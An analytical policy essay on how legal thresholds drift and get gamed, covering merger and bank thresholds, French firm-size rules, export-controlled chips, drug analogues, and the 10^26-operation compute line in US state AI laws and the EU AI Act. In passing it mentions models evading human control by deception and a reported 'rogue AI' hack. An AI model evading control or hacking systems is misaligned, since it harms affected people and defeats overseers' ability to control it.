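Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) puts the adjusted threshold at $126.4 million for 2025 and $133.9 million for 2026. The economy is thus about 2.7 times its base-year size in money terms, and the threshold has kept pace without a vote in Congress. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that recessions interrupt the usual yearly rise, and in 2010 the threshold fell from $65.2 million to $63.4 million.

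The yearly adjustment takes little work and leaves officials no room to favour an industry. But it preserves the original choice, including any mistake in it. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that after the threshold jumped to $50 million, officials investigated almost none of the newly exempt mergers, and companies bought more of their competitors in deals of that size. Because indexing builds on that threshold, it has kept comparable mergers exempt.

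### Silicon Valley Bank between two lines

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress did not index that threshold. In 2018 it raised the figure to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how far to apply the standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. US output had grown by about 37 per cent in money terms since 2010, so indexing the threshold to output would have raised it to only about $69 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a new judgement about which banks were dangerous.

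Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put its largely uninsured deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one.

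The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review lists four causes: failures by the bank's directors and managers, supervisors' failure to notice weaknesses, their slowness to act on those they found, and the lighter regime that followed the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve had raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision by at least three years.

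The Federal Reserve also worked out how the bank would have fared under the old rules. It would have faced yearly stress tests by its supervisors from 2020, whereas the new rules put the first one in 2024. It would also have had to meet a full liquidity requirement:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100 per cent. The bank's ratio would have been about 91 per cent in December 2022, a shortfall of around $8 billion, and by February 2023 the shortfall would have been about $14 billion.

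The old liquidity rule would have covered this bank. It applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and the bank passed the foreign-exposure mark in 2020. But regulators had dropped the foreign-exposure test when they rewrote their rules in 2019, so the gap should not be blamed on the move from $50 billion to $250 billion.

Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's caveat that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". Another $14 billion would not have covered even the first day of withdrawals. The bank might have been more cautious under the old rules, or might have cut its foreign business to stay below $10 billion.

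A newer review places more emphasis on the supervisors' role. According to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, said that they "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the findings as a preliminary reassessment of three earlier government reviews. If Bowman is right, supervisors might have been unwilling to enforce the duties that a lower threshold would have imposed. But the thresholds also affected how supervisors used what they knew. The bank entered the large-bank group with satisfactory ratings from a group for smaller banks, and the new team found it awkward to downgrade a firm that colleagues had just approved. Supervisors had also avoided applying large-bank expectations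 early.

Federal Reserve officials now want to index their thresholds, but disagree about which index to use. The world's biggest bank in 1930, Bank of America, had only $6 billion, about as much as a community bank has today. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*, Waller (2026) argues for indexing to nominal gross domestic product, the value of a country's output at current prices, because a bank that grows only as fast as the economy has not become more important to it. Some of the current proposals instead use a consumer price index for urban wage earners, about half of which reflects housing, transport and food. Waller sees no reason why those prices should determine a bank's capital.

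*Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates that adjusting thresholds for output would move five banks out of one regulatory category and drop two others below the large-bank line. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was drafting a five-year indexing mechanism for fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations, some of which had stood for four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

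Waller's argument is persuasive if a bank's danger depends on its share of the economy. Silicon Valley Bank was dangerous largely because its depositors knew one another, had mostly uninsured money there and rushed to withdraw it at the same time, which no measure of size would have shown. An indexed Dodd-Frank threshold would still have covered the bank, since $50 billion in 2010 corresponds to only about $92 billion in 2023.

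### Firms that stop at 49

French employers take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, these included setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff and following a special procedure for collective dismissals. Hiring the fiftieth employee is therefore unusually expensive, and French firms cluster just below that size.

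Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the cluster to estimate what the duties cost. They began with a model by the economist Robert Lucas in which more talented managers run larger firms. If no duties began at 50 workers, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. The duties should produce a bulge just below 50 and a shortage just above it, and should make all larger firms somewhat smaller because each worker costs them more. The researchers then estimated the burden that best explained these distortions in records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and found that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

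The loss to the economy is larger than the tax suggests, because productive firms stay too small and some workers lose their jobs if wages do not fall to compensate. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP if wages are as inflexible as they are in France, and 1.3 per cent if wages can fall freely. An earlier version of their paper estimated more than 5 per cent with rigid wages and less than 1 per cent with flexible ones. The bulge of firms at 49 employees is easy to see, but the estimated national loss depends heavily on an assumption about wages. The estimates also leave out whatever workers gain from safer workplaces and a say in decisions. And since firms declare their own headcounts to the tax authorities, some of those at 49 may have under-reported their staff instead of declining to hire.

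Either way, employers were shaping their firms to fit the number. The honest ones broke no law in doing so, and small firms as a group gained. An earlier version of the study found that workers bore most of the loss.

### Chips cut to fit

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded faster than any French employer. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions together. They had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and they had to reach 4,800 on a performance score:

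performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions, so the company could make a legal version by slowing the connection alone. By November it was offering the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed.

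CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that these chips were legal and quotes the Commerce Department's view that they could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, which rivalled the leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, dropped connection speed from the test. It kept the score threshold of 4,800 and added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) reports that a chip then needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92.

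SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars Deciphering Latest Restrictions* describes a loophole in which a supercomputer builder connects many chips that each stay below the main limit. The density limit addressed this loophole. A chip scoring 1,600 would now fall outside the rule only if it was larger than about 270 square millimetres, so this method required much more silicon. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new rule would cover both the A800 and the H800.

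Exporters also had to notify the government before selling certain chips just below the limits. This requirement generally began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20 was slow at arithmetic but had very fast memory, and memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can answer users. The rule's measure was better suited to training models than to running them, and running them was becoming more important.

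In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, partly because of the chip's memory. The government relented that summer, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent share. A January 2026 rule then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory also stayed below a set speed. The rule added memory to the test, but it also made chips eligible for a licence at scores more than four times the 2022 threshold for restricting them. Technical evidence supports adding memory much better than it supports allowing higher scores, which owed a lot to trade policy.

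### A standard behind the list

Drug laws face the same problem as chip controls, since a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly and sell something the list does not name. Officials can add the new drug to the list, but that takes time. Under the Analogue Act of 1986, American prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a banned one if it is meant for people to consume, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a tightly restricted drug, and its actual, intended or claimed effect is substantially similar too. In *United States v. Demott*, for example, the defendants sold two substances that officials added to the list only later.

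The "substantially similar" standard fills the gap but is vague. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", a type of stimulant, to a video store in Virginia. According to *United States v. Stephen McFadden*, two government experts told the jury that the ingredients were substantially similar to banned drugs, a defence expert disputed their methods, and the jury convicted him. *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting McFadden from the NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that scientists have no agreed test for whether structures are similar and that appeals courts apply markedly different tests.

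In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the federal drug laws, even if he could not identify it, or that he knew which substance he had and the features that make it an analogue. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces concerns about vagueness. It sent the case back because the jury instructions had not fully explained what McFadden had to know.

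This protects an innocent courier well. It helps a chemist much less, because someone who knows a molecule's structure and effects can be guilty even after honestly concluding that it was not similar enough. Experts still disagree, and juries have to settle the question case by case.

The Act requires a comparison with a listed drug, which makes its standard more definite than the "serious potential risk" clause that the Court struck down in *Johnson*, eight days after *McFadden*. But the list can grow. One of McFadden's products, 4-MEC, is now on it, so prosecutors can compare a newer substance with 4-MEC and, if that substance is listed too, compare a still newer one with it. An AI rule that covered models "substantially similar" to listed ones would need a fixed reference point, like the one *Sackett* gave the wetlands rule.

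### Grace periods and reserve powers

Governments have also tried to soften the effect of crossing a threshold. Since 2020, French firms have taken on many size-based duties only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold, which gives them less reason to avoid hiring a fiftieth worker. Such delays can be dangerous. Silicon Valley Bank crossed the $100 billion threshold in June 2021 and failed 21 months later, while still waiting for its first supervisory stress test. A grace period that suits a firm growing by a few workers a year would exempt most AI models for their entire commercial lives.

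A power to revise the rule works faster, and Congress can grant it in advance, as it did for chip exports and for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could have applied the full standards to Silicon Valley Bank but chose lighter ones. The Commerce Department has used its power repeatedly, and the uncertainty has cost companies money. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter when the H20 restriction began, largely for chips and supplies it had bought for the Chinese market. A fixed timetable for revisions would make such losses rarer, but designers would also know how long their next workaround would stay legal.

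## "Frontier model": what the compute line was meant to catch and what it catches now

The best-known number in AI law, 10^26 operations of training compute, began as a placeholder. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report to the US government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined twice. The first definition, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters and broad training data that performed well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control by deception. The second, meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer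 had trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The order therefore stated its purpose in words and used a number to make the reporting duty easy to apply. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had reached 10^26, so the line was just above existing systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then lawmakers elsewhere had borrowed the number.

### How the placeholder became the definition

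California's legislators expected the compute threshold to go out of date, and they tried two remedies in successive versions of a bill, SB 1047. The version that passed the state senate in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test addressed proxy drift, because a model that needed less compute to train would still count if it performed well enough. But nobody outside a laboratory could make the comparison it required. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, so a court would have had to imagine a 2024 model above the line, much as judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime before *Johnson*.

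After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the state assembly replaced the performance test with a cost test. The performance test would have extended the law to some models below the compute line, in case the line became too narrow. Under the amended bill, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, which would have kept the law from becoming too broad as computing got cheaper. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but not the $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

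A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has neither remedy. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that can do many kinds of task. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. State officials must reassess the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

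New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language.

| Law or bill | What makes a model count | What else the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 with mainly biological data | The Commerce Department could replace the technical conditions |
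| California SB 1047, May 2024 version (never enacted) | More than 10^26, or performance similar to a 2024 model above that line | – |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 at a cost over $10 million | An agency could change the compute figures from 2027 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 | The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
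| New York RAISE Act, original version | More than 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs | Also covered distilled models |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315, draft Great American AI Act (all 2026) | More than 10^26, as in California | No cost floor |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 | The developer can rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the line |

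The 2023 order paired the compute threshold with a description of the danger and gave a department the power to replace the threshold. Three years later, in three states, the threshold alone separates a frontier model from any other foundation model. Copying California makes compliance simpler, since a developer can do one calculation for every state. It also means that as the set of models above the threshold drifts, the definition changes in all of those states at once.

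The draft Great American AI Act would have put the same definition into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026, and it would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, attention had moved to three stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

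The consequences of being a frontier developer are getting heavier. The state laws deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But in November 2026 California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A rough definition may be good enough for deciding who publishes a report, but it is much less satisfactory for deciding who needs permission to release a product.

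### From two models to eighty

One complaint is that the line will soon catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast, based on a database of notable AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

They started from the total compute used for AI worldwide. The database suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis based on chip production suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and running finished models.

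Kumar and Manning next needed the size of the largest training run. In most recent years, the largest run had used 10 to 50 per cent of all the compute that went into training released models. They expected more companies to train at the top scale in future.

The last step was to divide the rest of the compute among smaller models. Between 2017 and 2023, each tenfold size band of models received, in total, about ten times as much compute as the band below it. In 2023, for example, 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. About 9 per cent went to the next band down.

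This pattern largely determines the forecast. If one band of models receives ten times as much compute as the band below it, and each of its models uses ten times as much, the two bands contain about the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more bands fit between it and a fixed line, each with a similar number of models, so the line catches more new models every year. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

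Kumar and Manning forecast that a line set instead at a tenth of the largest training run's compute, and moving with it, would catch only 14 to 16 models a year. They expect this number to stay stable to 2028, although the interval runs from 6 to 35. Faster growth in total compute would change the number little, because the largest run and the others would grow together.

Epoch AI's estimates put two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25 in April 2025. Its projection, quoted by the Center for Data Innovation, is roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That fits fairly well with a median forecast of 81 at the end of 2028.

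It is hard to say how many models were above the line in 2026, because developers seldom publish their training compute and any count has to rely on outsiders' estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed that public estimates for the company's Claude models were typically too high. If Anthropic and other leading developers have been economising on training compute, forecasts of how many models will be above the line are also too high, because they assume that developers will keep dividing their compute among large and small models as they did before 2024. One company's case is not enough to establish this, but it does show that a count based on public estimates could place some models on the wrong side of the line.

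Kumar and Manning also warn against treating their totals as the number of models that a law would cover. The totals may include models that are never offered in the EU or the United States, or that only generate images or video. But the database omits models that were not notable, and companies that modify someone else's model may also take on duties.

The burden also depends more on the number and size of developers than on the number of models. A developer with six frontier models needs only one safety framework, and a small company needs none under SB 53, even if its model is above the compute line. Eighty-one models might come from fifteen or twenty developers, some of them below the revenue limit. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, but the burden is fairly light as long as the duties are mostly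 to publish documents.

Whether 81 models would be too many also depends on what the line is for. That is clearly too many if the line is meant to pick out the few most advanced models of the day, but not necessarily if it is meant to catch models that can do serious harm. Training methods improve, so a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should usually be more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2023. Anyone who thinks the later model harmless has to argue that the original line was too low or that society has become better at defending itself. The word "frontier" supports the first purpose, but the executive order's longer definition supports the second, because it listed dangers and did not require a model to be among the most advanced.

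### Leading models under the line

The opposite complaint is that the line misses models it ought to catch. The best evidence for this is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used under 10^26 operations, in many cases "considerably less". He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

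*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic and says that the figure covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage. SB 53 also counts later training, so a developer could not attribute the result to a different counting method.

A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without being a "frontier model" in California, New York or Illinois. Its developer may still be covered, however. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a single large model brings a company under the law. xAI became a frontier developer through Grok 3, whatever the size of its later models. Anthropic is almost certainly still covered too, since "most" implies that some of its 2026 models were above the line and its revenue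 is far above $500 million. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and probably Claude Opus 5.5 were above the line, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it.

Such a company still has to publish its framework and protect whistleblowers. But it has to publish a report at release only for a new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic could release a smaller Claude model that outperformed everything else on the market without having to publish a report under California law. It publishes such reports anyway, so the practical loss is small for now, but reporting that was a legal duty has become voluntary without any change in the law.

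A company with no model above the line has none of these duties. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 was one of the leading models of its time, but its training compute was about a thirtieth of the American line and a third of the EU's. A Californian start-up that trained an equivalent model would not be a frontier developer, however much revenue it earned.

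Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. The expense of computing is reason enough to use less of it, and the law covers the company either way. A new laboratory would have more to gain from staying below the line. If it planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, cutting the run by a tenth would exempt it from the law, just as a French employer can avoid several duties by stopping at 49 workers.

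Lowering the compute line would not close every gap in these laws. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thought settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 53 very likely covers OpenAI as a company. The hack more likely fell outside the law because developers must report only a narrow list of incidents, which includes loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or injury.

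backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large computing centres, since a dangerous model might come from a centre too small to attract attention. According to guesses in the reply, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods were about three times as efficient. Building an equivalent model would then still take about 10^26. If so, the compute needed for today's strongest capabilities has only just fallen to the American line, and one more improvement would take it below.

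### How fast the line slips

The size of this effect depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, then for a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ (yearly improvement)^t

With a threefold improvement each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With a sixfold improvement each year, it falls by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The rates in the table are all published estimates.

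| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Slightly more than three years have passed since the executive order. Even at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement, the kind of model that Biden's officials had in mind would now take far less compute to train than either the EU or the American threshold. To keep its threshold at the same capability, a legislature would have to cut the number by two-thirds every year. Merger thresholds rise with the economy, so a company that was exempt last year usually stays exempt. An AI threshold that followed efficiency would instead fall,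 and would keep bringing in models that developers had already released.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers on models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) took a broader approach and estimated about sixfold a year. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare, so the paper used a statistical model to place many tests and models on a single scale.

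The two highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level on a widely used index of model performance, the analysis fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. The slope gives the yearly improvement. The median slope across levels was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These figures include gains from later stages of training.

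Critics reply that the steepest slopes start from unusually inefficient models, in particular Meta's Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers are thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for weaker methods, so a better-run company could easily beat them. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Five months later, DeepSeek V3 matched or beat it on most tests with less than a tenth of that compute. The difference surely came partly from new techniques and partly from Meta's inefficiency. The estimate would probably be close to the older ones if it excluded such starting points.

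This is a good objection if the question is how fast the best methods improve. It matters less to a regulator, who wants to know how soon a second developer can reach a dangerous capability while staying under the line, because that will happen sooner if the first developer was wasteful. But the high figures cannot hold for long at a single level of capability. A sixty-fold fall each year for three years would bring the compute requirement down to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, several hundred times less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. MIRI itself forecasts only the following year's fall, which it puts at about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and 200-fold.

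How much compute a new method saves also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one design saves about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it at 10^25. Researchers who test the design only on small models will underestimate how much it saves on the largest. A regulator who applies a figure measured on the largest models to small ones will overestimate the savings.

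All the outside estimates also rely on guesses about how much compute companies used. If outsiders overestimated the compute for every Claude model by the same proportion, their estimates of yearly improvement would not change. If they overestimated it most for the newest models, which seems likely when companies disclose less and methods change quickly, efficiency has been improving faster than the estimates show.

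### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute lines know that compute is an imperfect proxy. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, for example, calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions of this kind easily lose touch with their purpose. Supporters favor compute anyway because developers can estimate the total before training begins, and because it is easy to measure and hard to manipulate. Capability tests, by contrast, cannot be run until the model exists. A compute line also only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, not determine which ones are dangerous.

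The first advantage still holds. Anthropic knew which of its models were above 10^26, and any developer planning a large run can calculate its compute months ahead. A regulator can therefore learn of the run and ask about safeguards before the model exists.

Checking a model's total training compute is easy for someone with access to the company's records, but it can be nearly impossible for anyone else. Even outsiders who study training compute for a living overestimated Claude's. A regulator who relies on published information will make the same mistakes, and a rival or journalist will not be able to tell whether a company has wrongly left itself out.

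The idea of using the compute line as a first filter holds up worst. A first filter can flag many harmless models, because somebody examines them afterwards and releases them from further duties. But nobody examines the models it doesn't flag, so it must not miss dangerous ones. Rising compute budgets make it flag more harmless models, and improving efficiency makes it miss more dangerous ones. According to Kaplan, it already misses some of the most capable models in the world.

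The EU's compute line works as a filter. It is ten times lower than the American one, and the Commission can change it. A developer whose model is above the line can argue that it doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it. The American state laws classify models by compute alone, so a mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model, while a world-leading one trained with less does not. The filter argument is therefore a good defence of the European design, but not of the state laws.

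A line that moved with the largest training run would avoid the crowding that Kumar and Manning forecast, but it would make these omissions worse. The line would rise as the biggest companies built larger models, while the compute needed for any given capability kept falling. A developer would also need to know the size of its rivals' largest run to tell whether the law applied to its own, which would remove the certainty that makes compute attractive as a measure.

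Lowering the American line to 10^25 would be simpler. On the median forecasts, it would roughly double the number of models above the line by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165, which is a modest burden if most of them require only a report. But efficiency gains would cancel out the tenfold cut in about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in fifteen months if it improves sixfold.

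## What counts toward the compute total

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations can't be applied to a model until someone decides which operations count. Several stages use computation. The developer first pretrains the model on enormous amounts of text, some of which may be synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. The developer then fine-tunes it on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Other companies may train the finished model further or distil it into a smaller one. The model also uses computation each time someone runs it.

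The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, adds that this covers methods meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule, which the law firm Orrick sets out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

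| Stage | EU, as the European Commission reads the Act | California, as Orrick summarises the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts: "pre-training" | Counts: "the original training run" |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public, "including discarded data" | No mention |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule, though not by name | Counts: "reinforcement learning" |
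| Fine-tuning by the maker | Counts: "fine-tuning" | Counts: "any subsequent fine-tuning" |
| Modification by another company | Usually matters only if "greater than a third" of the original training compute | "Other material modifications" count, with no percentage |
| Distillation | The larger model's own training "need not be included" | No mention |
| Use | Outside the count, which covers only work "prior to deployment" | No mention |

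### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best ten. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, its compute does not count, because the experiment helps only by teaching the researchers something. The rule is less clear for a developer who generates a million samples, keeps three and learns mainly that the method is poor.

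Filtering raises a similar problem. A developer might run a small model over trillions of words to remove the useless ones, which should improve the main model. The Commission does not mention this step, which neither generates text nor adjusts the main model. In reinforcement learning, a separate "reward model" often scores the main model's attempts. The Commission leaves out the computation used to train the reward model but does not say whether to count the computation used to run it.

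The Commission also notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. A revision to its guidelines could therefore move models above or below the 10^25 threshold, even if the number in the Act stays the same.

Even a developer who knows what to count has to estimate the amount. One method that the Commission accepts starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

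Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips for 50 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the chips average 42 per cent of that peak, the total is about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line, but at 47 per cent it is about 1.02 × 10^25, above the line. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, so a model with a reported total of 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

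Some margin is unavoidable because developers have to make their first estimate before the large pretraining run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. If the first estimate is below it, they have to keep tracking the total for as long as they develop the model.

### The same training by two companies

Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and then receives another 2 × 10^24. If its maker does the extra training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The Commission treats everything a maker does after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, so this model exceeds the EU threshold. The law presumes it has "high-impact capabilities", and its maker must assess and reduce systemic risks unless it can rebut the presumption.

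The outcome is different if another company does the same training. The AI Act does not say when a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider", the Act's word for whoever is responsible for it. The Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A third of 9 × 10^24 is 3 × 10^24, so the second company, with 2 × 10^24, does not become the provider of a new model. Its model would not face the presumption, even though an identical model trained entirely by the first company would.

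If the second company made a slightly larger modification, using 3.1 × 10^24 operations of extra training, it would normally become a provider. The Commission also says that the total for a model built from existing weights, or parameters, should include the computation used to produce them. The company's total would then apparently be 1.21 × 10^25 operations. It would go straight from having no duties as a model provider to facing the presumption of high-impact capabilities, skipping the lighter duties in between.

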